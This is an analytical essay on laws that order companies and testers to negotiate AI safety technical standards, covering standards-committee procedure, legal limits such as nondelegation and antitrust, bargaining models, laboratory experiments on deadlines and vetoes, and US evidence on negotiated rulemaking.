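# Multi-stakeholder development of AI safety technical standards under a legislative mandate

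## Laws that order an agreement and leave its content open

A negotiated mandate is a law that requires or rewards an agreed technical measure without specifying what the measure is. The legislature fixes the aim, and sometimes the parties, a deadline and a reward. Companies, testers, rightsholders or other interested groups then work out the content. For example, section 512(i) of US copyright law protects online services from liability only if they accommodate whatever protective technology the industries agree on. The European Union's AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems to European committees. The result is usually a technical standard, a written specification of how people must build, test or manage a product or process.

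A legislature has other ways to get a technical rule. It can write the technical content into the statute, as the AI Act does in one provision, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took at least 10²⁵ elementary calculations. It can hand the job to an agency, which drafts a rule, takes public comments and makes the final choice itself. Or it can do nothing, and firms may settle on a standard anyway. Mueller and Yoo (2025), who argue for governing AI through private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recount how Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks without any law behind it.

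Voluntary standards tend to be patchy where following them brings no commercial gain. *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) gives the example of model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their AI models, where each company decides what to include. Meta disclosed the training data of its first LLaMA model in the card but left it out for Llama 2. A negotiated mandate is meant to add legal pressure while still letting private parties write the standards.

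### Five parts, and what each does to the bargaining

Any negotiated mandate has to specify who must agree, on what, and by when, what they gain by agreeing, and what happens if they do not (the fallback).

A hypothetical law orders the developers of the largest AI models and a group of independent testing organisations to agree, within 18 months, on a test for whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that runs the test and acts on the result is protected from liability, an arrangement called a safe harbour. If the parties don't agree by the deadline, a regulator writes the test.

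Suppose stricter tests cost developers more, the testers prefer stricter ones, and a negotiated test comes with a safe harbour worth $5 million per model to developers. Everyone expects the regulator's test to cost developers $15 million per model, with no safe harbour. Developers will then accept any negotiated test that costs less than $20 million, because refusing means paying $15 million and forgoing the $5 million safe harbour. The testers will refuse anything weaker than the regulator's test, because they can wait for it. The negotiated test will therefore cost developers between $15 million and $20 million per model.

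Without the fallback, the same people with the same preferences would settle between zero and 5, because developers lose only the safe harbour by refusing and the testers have nothing better to wait for. So the fallback affects how strict the test is as well as whether there is one. If the legislature keeps the fallback but drops the reward, developers will accept at most 15 and testers will want at least 15, so the only room for a deal is whatever either side would give up for certainty.

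The fallback has no force without a deadline, because the regulator would never step in and the range would return to between zero and 5. A distant deadline suits developers almost as well as none, since they can keep releasing models in the meantime.

If a law required agreement only among developers, they would agree on a test that costs them almost nothing. Requiring every developer's signature would create a holdout, a party that blocks agreement because it does better without one. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download cannot add safeguards afterwards, so failing the test might mean it cannot release a model at all, and a $5 million reward would not persuade it to sign.

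The stakes also depend on what the parties must agree on. Developers would probably agree quickly on a common format for reporting test results, but the format wouldn't prevent anyone from releasing a dangerous model. If the law also requires a score above which no model may be released, the result can keep a developer's product off the market, so developers will fight harder over the score than over the testing method.

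The legal reward for following a standard can vary widely. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc surveys American state laws and bills that refer to outside AI standards. Texas gives firms that follow a recognised risk framework an affirmative defence, an argument that a defendant must raise and prove. A Washington bill would presume that such firms comply with the statute. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect them from product liability suits, while California only requires developers to disclose whether and how far they use outside standards. Most of these measures point to existing frameworks, so they require no negotiation, but a legislature that orders a negotiation could offer the same range of rewards. Developers have little reason to bargain if they only have to disclose, but a full safe harbour gives them a strong reason both to bargain and to seek a test they are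 sure to pass.

### Four tests of success

Four tests show whether a negotiated mandate succeeded: whether the parties agreed, whether they agreed on time, whether firms used the measure, and whether the measure achieved its purpose.

A standard can win agreement and still fail in practice. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produced Open Systems Interconnection, a carefully planned architecture for computer networks that many governments backed. Mueller and Yoo describe how engineers found the design far too complex to be practical, and how it was displaced by the internet's own protocols, which their designers had tested in working software. The failure of a safety standard can be harder to notice, because firms may adopt an unproven one and everyone may then believe that a danger is under control when it is not.

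### How a standards committee works

Much of this negotiating happens inside standards bodies, organisations whose committees write technical standards under published rules of procedure. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards organisations, one for each country, and companies mostly take part through experts nominated by those organisations. ISO/IEC (2026), the current edition of their common rules, sets out the following procedure.

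| Stage | What happens | Default time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the project, and at least four or five must commit experts | 12-week ballot |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | None set |
| Committee | Countries comment; the committee answers every comment and redrafts until its chair finds consensus | 8 weeks per draft |
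| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | 12-week vote |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text that nobody may change technically | 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

A draft passes the enquiry and approval votes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. The three ballots and one round of comments take 38 weeks, not including time to write the draft or settle disputes. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months.

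ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, after a real attempt to reconcile the arguments. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must hear it and try in good faith to resolve it, but the objector has no veto if they fail.

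That leaves the chair a good deal of discretion. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body in which civil society groups hold 15% of the seats and most of them object to a decision. The other 85% could still reach consensus despite those objections. A rule that required consensus within each class of participants would prevent this, but it would also give each class something close to a veto.

American practice deals with the problem partly through rules on committee membership. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards developers, sets minimum rules in ANSI (2025). Its traditional measure of balance is that no single interest category, such as producers or users, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. Committees must also answer objections in writing and offer an appeal.

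### Why legislatures hand over the decision

The most common argument is expertise. Mueller and Yoo note that private salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000, which no regulator can match, and that the people who build AI systems see the failures first. They also think governments have a poor record of choosing technology. Their main example is the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme to let American police read encrypted messages, which officials abandoned after a researcher found serious flaws in it. US federal policy already leans towards outside standards. In Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget aims to minimise agencies' reliance on standards unique to government.

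Buy-in is a more persuasive argument than speed for having private groups write the standards. According to regulatory theory, firms that helped write a requirement are more likely to carry it out in earnest. Private groups can also convene without waiting for legal authority, while agency rules can take years. But formal committees can take years too, as the 36-month limit at ISO and IEC suggests. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of government because the procedures that slow them down also make their decisions legitimate.

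Legislators also leave the standard to a committee so that they don't have to vote on how much help a model may give a would-be attacker before it counts as dangerous, or on how many false alarms developers should have to put up with.

### The objection, and the legal controls on it

The usual objection to these laws is that they leave public decisions to private parties. Setting a test for bias means deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, and setting a test for dangerous capabilities means deciding how much risk other people should bear. Voters cannot choose or remove the people who make these decisions. Large companies also pay specialists to work on standards full time, while a charity with two policy staff may be entitled to attend but unable to follow the drafts, let alone notice that a technical detail favours one firm.

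Mueller and Yoo reply that rich firms also dominate agency rulemaking, and that the AI industry is too divided to act as a bloc because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders want different things. Both points are fair, but their broader argument relies on standards being voluntary, so that the market can reject a bad one. That argument weakens once a law shields firms from liability for following the standard, because firms will then adopt it for the shield, even if the standard is bad.

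In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can give government power to private parties. The Supreme Court long ago upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed terms that a public commission could approve, disapprove or modify. *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) summarises that precedent as requiring the private body to be subordinate to an agency. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same idea to a private company that administers telecommunications subsidies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that private recommendations are acceptable if they cannot take effect without an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The agency therefore need not review them very closely.

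Courts disagree about how much supervision a private rule-maker needs. A 2020 law lets a private authority make rules for horse racing, and Congress amended it in 2022 so that the Federal Trade Commission could change those rules. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* records that one federal appeals court upheld the scheme in December 2025 and another struck it down in June 2026. In the later ruling, the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that *Consumers' Research* did not change its analysis. The invented law would be safer if the regulator had to approve the negotiated test before it could bind anyone.

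Antitrust law is a second control, because rivals who agree on how to make or test their products may be restraining competition. A 2004 statute exempts standards bodies from automatic liability, but only if their procedures provide openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Competition Policy International (2019) describes a case similar to the invented one. NSS Labs, which tested security software, sued a testing-standards group whose members included the software maker Symantec. The Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss the claim of automatic liability, because it was unclear whether the group met the statutory definition. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found no generally accepted definition of balance and wide variation in practice.

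Procedural appeals can be effective within their limits. In ANSI (2026), an appeal panel withdrew approval from a training standard for forensic document examiners. Seven people had complained in January 2024 that one faction dominated the process, and the developer had no evidence that anyone had investigated. The panel added that one faction can dominate a committee even when its numbers are balanced. It did not decide whether the complaint was right, and it refused to order the part-time route to qualification that the appellant wanted, because it had no power over technical content. None of these controls lets a court or panel reject a safety standard just because it is too weak.

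### Why AI safety is a hard subject for standards

A regulator can limit air pollution by capping a quantity that instruments measure, but AI has few such quantities. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, lists what a good AI standard has to cover: required performance, disclosure about data, methods of validation, protection against attacks, and the acceptable level of risk. Several of these are unresolved for the bioweapon test. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers have to infer the danger from substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks. A low score may mean that the model is safe, or that the testers did not know how to elicit its capabilities. These difficulties may be why most of the dozens of AI standards from the joint ISO and IEC committee concern management, concepts and terminology.

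The technology also changes faster than the procedure. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve a particular use, then had to rework it because of ChatGPT. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training computation. Mueller and Yoo cite both episodes as arguments against legislation, but a committee standard with a fixed threshold would have become just as outdated.

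ISO/IEC allow a preliminary stage, with no target dates, for technologies too immature to standardise, and a committee that cannot settle every technical issue in time can publish an interim specification. A legislature has reason to set a deadline anyway, since waiting for proven methods leaves the public exposed in the meantime. For the invented law, the sensible compromise is probably to require a provisional test by the first deadline and set fixed dates for revising it. If the test took three years to agree on and could not then be changed, it would be designed around models that developers had long since replaced.

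## What bargaining models and laboratory experiments predict

In the bioweapon example, everyone knew that the regulator would write a test if the talks failed. Legislatures can rarely promise that, because the agency may lack the staff or a new government may drop the plan. Economists have modeled what firms should concede when the fallback is uncertain, and how long rivals should hold out when each hopes the other will give way. Laboratory experiments, mostly with students bargaining over small sums, give some evidence on whether people behave as the models predict.

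### An uncertain threat

In the standard model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator negotiates a cut in pollution under the threat of a mandatory rule. Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the other party as one firm or a single representative of an industry.

In the simplest form of the model, the rule would cost the firm C and would follow with probability p if the talks failed. Refusing therefore costs the firm p × C on average, so a firm that looks only at average cost will accept any measure that costs no more than that. If C is 100, the firm will accept a measure costing up to 20 when p is 0.2 and up to 80 when p is 0.8.

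The developers' limit of $20 million per model in the bioweapon example applies only if the regulator is certain to introduce its test. If the chance were only one in five, they would pay $3 million to avoid the test instead of $15 million, and their limit would fall to $8 million.

The most the firm would spend on an agreement is therefore p × C, and the parties may settle on less. Segerson and Miceli (1997) note in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that voluntary agreements can cost less than mandatory rules because firms have more flexibility. Suppose the firm could deliver all of the rule's protection for 75 instead of 100, with partial protection costing proportionally less. At p = 0.8, the regulator should refuse anything below 80% of the rule's protection, which would cost the firm 60. The firm would spend up to 80, enough to deliver about 107% of the rule's protection.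 The agreement could therefore be weaker or stronger than the rule, depending on who bargains better. At p = 0.2, the range is 20% to about 27%, and the regulator can't get more than that however well it bargains.

Firms can also spend money to lower p. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a mandatory quota as the outcome of a lobbying contest between a green group and a polluters' group. In this model, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the quota. Even so, a firm facing a rule that costs 100 would pay lobbyists up to 30 to cut p from 0.8 to 0.5, which would lower its ceiling in the negotiation from 80 to 50.

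With many firms, free riding is also a problem, because each would prefer that the others do the work needed to avoid the rule. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry-wide target backed by the threat of an emissions tax. They found that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part. Suppose meeting the target costs 360 in total, and the tax would cost each of ten firms 100. Four firms can meet the target for 90 each. If one left, the other three would face 120 each, more than the tax, and would give up, so all ten firms would be taxed. All four therefore stay, and the other six pay nothing.

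This works for pollution, because a tonne less from one factory makes up for a tonne more from another, but it works badly for dangerous AI models. If four developers test carefully and six don't, an attacker can use a model from one of the six.

### Two sides that each hope the other gives way

The threat model leaves out time, so it doesn't show how long an agreement might take. Suppose instead that two equally placed companies each want their own test to become the standard. Winning rather than conceding is worth v to either company, and every month without a standard costs each of them c. They can't compromise, and neither can pay the other to concede. Economists call this a war of attrition. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* traces it to John Maynard Smith, who used it to analyse animals that display at each other until one gives up.

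A predictable plan fails in this game. If one company were sure to give up after ten months, its rival would simply wait for eleven. Each company therefore has to concede at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer:

- Waiting one more month costs c.
- If the rival concedes with probability h in that month, waiting brings an expected gain of h × v.
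- The two balance when h = c/v.
- Either company may be the one to concede, so the talks end at a rate of 2c/v per month.
- The average delay is the inverse of that rate, v/(2c).

Strictly, h is a rate in continuous time, but the difference hardly matters when h is small. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) gives the same rule for a single player's waiting time, with the cost of delay set to one per unit of time.

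With v = 24 and c = 1, each company concedes at a rate of 1/24 per month, and the average delay is 12 months. About 22% of such negotiations would still be running after 18 months, and about 5% after three years. Because the rate of concession never changes, the expected remaining wait after a year of deadlock is still 12 months.

Each company loses an average of 12 to delay for an even chance of winning 24, so together they lose, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Making delay more painful doesn't reduce this loss. If c doubles, the average wait falls to six months, but each company still loses an average of 12. Halving v, the advantage of winning, halves both the average wait and the average loss.

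If one party gains from delay, however, it never concedes, because holding out brings in money every month and keeps open its chance of winning. Its opponent's best move is to surrender at once, as long as the party that gains from delay wants some standard. If that party prefers no standard, even surrender may not produce one. Online services bargaining over copyright technology may be in this position, because their safe harbour does not depend on reaching an agreement.

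A dated fallback can give such a party a reason to sign. Suppose a developer gains 1 for each month without a test, would lose 10 under the negotiated test, and would lose 30 under a regulator's test that arrives in month 12. The developer, which would never sign without the fallback, now does best by signing just before month 12, when it has gained 12 from waiting.

### Whether waiting picks the better standard

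In the models discussed so far, delay has no benefit. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, asked whether it might serve a purpose. In their model, each of two companies knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. Both benefit if a good standard wins, but the company that proposed it benefits more.

A company with a poor proposal has less to gain from winning, and if it concedes it will probably share in something better. It therefore gives up sooner, and the better proposal wins, but only after a delay. The delay grows with the gap between the winner's and the loser's shares, which Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, and there is no delay when the gap is zero.

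To apply their formulas, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the winner gets twice the loser's share. If the proposals score 0.2 and 0.9, the weaker side gives up early and delay destroys only 4% of the standard's value. If they score 0.8 and 0.9, both sides hold out much longer and delay destroys 64%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is equivalent to waiting about ten years for a slightly better standard, and choosing a proposal at random on the first day would have been far better.

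Farrell and Simcoe therefore add a neutral party that cannot judge the proposals but can end the contest by choosing one at random. The table applies their model to the same spread of qualities. A perfect standard adopted immediately would score 1.

| How the parties choose | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss on the first day | 0.50 | 0.50 |
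| Hold out until one side concedes | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Hold out, with a neutral tie-break at the best moment | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Better proposal adopted at once (the ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The neutral party does best by letting the weakest proposals drop out before it steps in. At a discount rate of 10%, that means waiting about 14 months in the first case and about seven in the second. The more the parties stand to gain from winning, the sooner the neutral party should step in.

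A government agency could play this part if it had to choose by a certain date but would accept an earlier consensus. So could a neutral committee member with a deciding vote. Either arrangement weakens the veto that lets each side hold out under a consensus rule.

But a tie-break that comes too late only slows concessions, while one that comes too early leads to a rush of concessions at the deadline, which tempts the neutral party to allow time for more. The parties can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe an early date will hold unless a statute binds the neutral party to it. A deadline that only ends the talks is even weaker, because the parties can start them again.

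Holding more meetings shouldn't help much either, because the parties are waiting for each other to give in. In its 1994 annual report, cited by Farrell and Simcoe, the IEC said that approval and publication had become 60% faster, while the earlier technical stages took about as long as before.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes other ways for committees to get out of a deadlock. They can start before companies have committed to a design, or agree on only part of a standard. One dispute over computer modems ended when the committee put both competing protocols into the standard. That was tolerable for modems, but a safety standard with two rival tests would let each developer pick the easier one. Starting early also has a drawback, because people may not yet know what a good test looks like.

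The model's encouraging result, that waiting selects for quality, probably does not carry over to AI safety. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard and that both gain from quality. This might be true of two developers with rival formats for reporting test results, but it is not true of a developer and a testing organisation arguing over how strict a test should be, because a stricter test that is better for the public may be worse for the developer. In that case the side that can wait longer wins, and its willingness to wait is not evidence that its test is good. Farrell and Simcoe also note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, which would favour the large firms' proposals.

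### Fallbacks that nobody is meant to use

In both models, the parties might end up living with the fallback. Contract law has a different kind of fallback, called a penalty default. When a contract leaves a gap, a court fills it with a default rule. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) defines a penalty default as one that fills the gap in a way at least one party dislikes. It is meant to make the parties write their own term and, by doing so, reveal information.

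Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the concept in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. In one of their examples, from American sales law, a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but will refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Buyers and sellers know the quantity they want and can write it down in seconds, while a court would have to reconstruct it from evidence.

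Developers are in a similar position, since they know more than any regulator about what their models can do. If the fallback is a mild test written by a poorly informed agency, they can keep that knowledge to themselves and wait. If the fallback is a ban on releasing any model above a certain size, they have a strong reason to present evidence and propose a test.

But the testing organisations may lose nothing from a ban. They could then refuse every proposal, and the power to hold out would pass from the developers to them. A better penalty would hurt both sides, for example by also letting the regulator hire other testers.

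A harsh penalty also has to be believable. If a ban would cost developers 1,000 but they see only a 5% chance of enforcement, its expected cost to them is 50. An ordinary rule that would cost them 100 and has an 80% chance of arriving has an expected cost of 80, so the milder fallback would induce them to concede more. In contract law, the penalty is credible because courts apply it routinely. A legislature needs a fixed date and nearly automatic enforcement to achieve the same effect. Even in contract law, according to Boardman, scholars have argued over which rules, if any, are penalty defaults, so there are few undisputed examples to copy.

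### Deadlines in the laboratory

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the classic experiments on bargaining deadlines in 1988. People had a fixed time to bargain, and many of their agreements came just before the deadline. When the researchers changed the terms of the bargaining, this pattern changed much less than other features of the outcome.

Professional negotiators also seem to settle close to the deadline. Karrass (2015), a negotiation trainer writing on his company's blog, recalls a doctoral experiment in which 120 professional negotiators had an hour to settle, and many did so only minutes or seconds before the end. His recollection is weak evidence, but real disputes provide some support. In a sample of civil cases that Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial.

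*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019) reports that disagreement was more common when time was short, and that the rush of last-moment agreements was not a robust effect. A short deadline may therefore prevent agreement instead of speeding it up. Even if the parties agree by the deadline, there may be no time left for anyone to check the text. A legislature that needs a safety test by a certain date should probably set the parties' deadline several months earlier.

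### Vetoes in the laboratory

*Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, provides the best evidence on vetoes. It tests James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 claim that requiring everyone's consent protects each member of a group but also tempts each to hold out for more.

Miller and Vanberg recruited 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. In each round, all three players proposed a split and voted on all the proposals, and the computer then picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. The students played 15 times for money, in new groups each time.

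In theory, every first-round proposal should have passed. A player who rejects an offer can expect an average of £6, which is a third of the remaining £18 and 30% of the original sum. A proposer should therefore offer £6 to as many people as the rule requires, and they should accept. In practice, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference was significant at the 5% level, although the test treated votes by the same students as independent.

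Part of the gap arises because three people have to agree instead of two. But individuals were also tougher under unanimity. Of the students offered the theoretical minimum, 64% rejected it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that rejecting an offer is risky under majority rule because the next proposal may leave that player out, while a veto removes this risk. They could follow only a few rejections into the next round. In those cases, students who had turned down 28% on average then received offers averaging 32%.

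Unanimity cost little in this experiment. Each failure destroyed £2, so the expected loss in the first round was about 60p per group under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. Players left out under majority rule lost more. In the last ten periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under that rule gave one player nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30%. If a legislature adopts majority voting to save time, a standards committee may leave out the interests of members such as independent testers or a civil society group.

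Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which only one of three players could block any decision. That player got a larger share, and the groups took longer to agree.

Later experiments in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) again found more delay under unanimity than under majority rule, in both small and large groups. Proposals also failed more often in larger groups under both rules. The delay added by unanimity did not grow with group size, although Miller and Vanberg had expected it to. The voting rules of formal standards bodies fall between these two, because a large minority can block an ISO vote but a single country cannot. These experiments did not test an intermediate rule of that kind.

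### Threats in the laboratory

Experiments on farm runoff come closest to testing the threat model. Many farms pollute the same water, and a regulator can measure the total but not each farm's share. Under the policy Segerson and Wu proposed, farmers first get a chance to meet a target voluntarily. If the group fails, the farmers pay a tax based on the total pollution.

A threat of this kind can produce two opposite outcomes. Suppose ten farms can meet the target only if each spends 10, and each must pay a tax of 30 if the group misses it. If nine farms cut their pollution, the tenth should too, because spending 10 is better than paying 30. If none of the others do, the tenth should do nothing either, even if the tax were 300, because it would have to pay the tax whether or not it spent the 10.

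The shape of the tax can give each farm a reason to comply whatever the others do. If every farm paid 12 for each farm that failed to cut its pollution, a farm that spent 10 on cutting its own would always save 12. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, designed a policy with this property, in which the regulator can choose settings that make compliance the only stable outcome. They compared it experimentally with Segerson and Wu's policy. The severity of the threatened tax and whether participants could communicate were both critical to the results.

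The first finding fits both the p × C model and the view that voluntary approaches work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) attributes that view to several scholars. The p × C model has only one firm, so it doesn't cover the second finding. Talking probably helps because participants learn whether the others will do their part. That is an argument for letting AI developers meet and discuss compliance openly, although they could also use the meetings to agree on a weak test.

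### From students to companies

An experiment can change one rule and hold everything else constant. No real negotiation offers that comparison, because legislatures choose voting rules and deadlines to suit each dispute. When the same person becomes less willing to accept the same offer once everyone has a veto, the veto is the likely cause. Companies will probably notice the bargaining advantage of a veto too, since they can hire people to look for it.

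The size of the effect may not carry over to standards committees. The gap of 17 percentage points between majority rule and unanimity comes from students dividing £20 in groups of three. Company negotiators answer to employers and will meet again on other committees. They may be more patient than students, or more careful of their reputations. Miller and Vanberg concede that their game was highly structured and that the players couldn't talk. They expected further delay under unanimity if players could state demands beforehand.

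Delay also hurt all three players equally in the Oxford game, because the money shrank. An AI developer that can keep selling its model while the talks continue has no such reason to hurry. The experiment therefore probably understates how long a holdout could block a safety standard.

The students also knew exactly what they were dividing, and three players could split £20 fairly without hurting anyone else. Parties to a safety standard may disagree about whether a test measures danger, and many of the people the standard should protect take no part in the negotiation. Developers and testers could quickly and unanimously agree on a test that misses the danger.

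## What statistics and surveys show about negotiated rules and standards committees

Since 1983, US federal agencies have sometimes drafted rules through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency convenes a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to try to agree on a proposed rule. Philip Harter, an administrative law expert and the procedure's leading advocate, and other supporters expected it to bring faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Congress gave the procedure a legal basis in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

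*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) describes the procedure under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act. The head of the agency first considers whether a limited number of identifiable interests are affected, whether a balanced committee is possible, and whether it is likely to agree within a fixed time. The agency then publishes a notice naming the interests and their proposed representatives, and anyone who feels unrepresented can apply to join. A committee normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency. Consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously choose another rule. The agency puts the agreed text out for public comment like any other proposal, and may change or drop it.

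Agencies usually decide whether to negotiate a rule, but Congress sometimes orders them to. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) lists such orders for rules on driving licences, public housing funds and school assessments. These orders resemble a negotiated mandate, except that the agency still decides the final rule.

If negotiations fail, the agency writes the rule alone, and that prospect can give both sides a reason to negotiate. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes an example from a dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, measured over 30-day averages, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90%, measured over three-hour averages. Neither side liked the proposal, and within two months they agreed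 on 90% measured over a full year. The longer averaging period gave the plant more leeway on days when its emissions were high. Five water and irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had taken no part in the talks. They sued, but the court upheld the rule.

### Did negotiation save time?

Coglianese searched the Federal Register, where agencies must announce their rules, and found 67 negotiated rulemakings up to the end of 1996. Agencies had issued a final rule in 35 of them and abandoned 13, and the other 19 were still pending.

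He measured the time from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. The 35 finished rules took an average of 835 days, with a median of 651. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days, and one of the parties withdrew during the process. Only 13 of the 35 were finished within 18 months, the deadline in the bioweapon example, although these times include the public comment period after the talks.

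To find out whether negotiation saved time, Coglianese compared negotiated and ordinary rules at the EPA, which had issued 12 of the 35 negotiated rules. When he counted all 12, most of the eleven-month saving claimed by supporters disappeared. Supporters had considered that saving proven because Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong reported in 1992 that four negotiated EPA rules took 778 days on average, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules in general.

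The two studies also measured time from different starting points. Kerwin and Furlong used internal EPA files, which, for the four rules they studied, begin an average of 131 days before the public announcement. The table adds 131 days to Coglianese's figures as a rough correction.

| EPA rules counted | Mean, corrected (days) | Median, corrected (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,144 | 908 |
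| The same, without the two slowest | 912 | 877 |
| The 12 plus three pending rules, as if finished at the end of 1996 | 1,260 | 1,235 |
| Substantial EPA rules in general | 1,108 | 872 |

The second row matters because Harter objected to some of the cases. One of the two slowest rules, on leaks from chemical equipment, was late because Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the talks and the EPA included the agreed text in a much bigger rule. Coglianese accepted these facts but noted that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. A defender of negotiation might also exclude the other slow case, the farmworker rule, because its committee never reached full consensus.

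Without those two, negotiation appears to save about six months on average. But the median barely changes and still matches the median for ordinary rules. The typical negotiated rule therefore took about as long as any other, even though this comparison favours negotiation because it still includes the slowest ordinary rules.

Coglianese counted time only from the date the agency announced the negotiation. That rebuts Harter's further objection that Federal Register dates make negotiation look slow because some agencies had published proposals long before they decided to negotiate.

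Most of the evidence goes against a more serious worry, that agencies negotiate their hardest rules, which would have taken longer anyway. The Act directs agencies to look for cases where agreement is likely, and an EPA report described the agency's negotiated rules as "second-tier". A third of them counted as major, close to the 29% among the significant rules that Kerwin and Furlong studied. The political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright found in 1999 that negotiated rules took longer than ordinary ones, even though agencies tended to negotiate where they expected a quick result.

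Calendar time also understates the effort that negotiated rules take. Staff can set an ordinary rule aside for months while they work on something else, but a negotiation takes up the time of everyone on the committee. An early EPA review found that the agency's negotiators spent far more time on negotiated rules than managers normally spent on a rule.

### Did it keep rules out of court?

Supporters of negotiation often said that 80% of EPA rules were challenged in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis to support it. Between 1987 and 1991 the EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases in the appeals courts, a rate of 26%. For significant rules under two major laws, on air pollution and hazardous waste, the rate was 35%.

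Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%. With so few rules, this doesn't show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would still occur about 21% of the time. But the result is evidence against the supporters' claim that negotiation had cut the challenge rate to 20%, since six or more challenges would then occur only about 2% of the time.

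Harter answered that a lawsuit counts against negotiation only if the agency issued the agreed text unchanged. He told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a rule issued that way. In *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Kerwin and Langbein (1995) similarly argued that the lawsuits over a negotiated rule on cleaner petrol concerned issues outside the committee's agreement.

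Coglianese's count leaves out a separate rule on ethanol, which a court struck down and which is easy to confuse with the petrol rule. Most of the objections in the chemical equipment case concerned parts of the larger rule that nobody had negotiated. The water suppliers' association had sat on the committee for a rule on drinking water data. It sued over a monitoring procedure that it said was missing from the proposal, but later withdrew the suit.

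But Harter's claim was too strong. In negotiations over wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that furniture makers would switch to other hazardous chemicals. The parties agreed to list such chemicals as "of potential concern", which placed little burden on the furniture makers because they weren't using them. Three chemical industry associations that had no seat on the committee then challenged the list. In the asbestos case, an industry group sued even though it had signed the committee's limited consensus statement.

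Harter's narrower test also makes a fair comparison impossible. It excludes lawsuits over the parts of a rule that nobody agreed on, but an ordinary rule has no agreed text, so the same exclusion can't be applied to it and only the broad count treats both kinds of rule alike.

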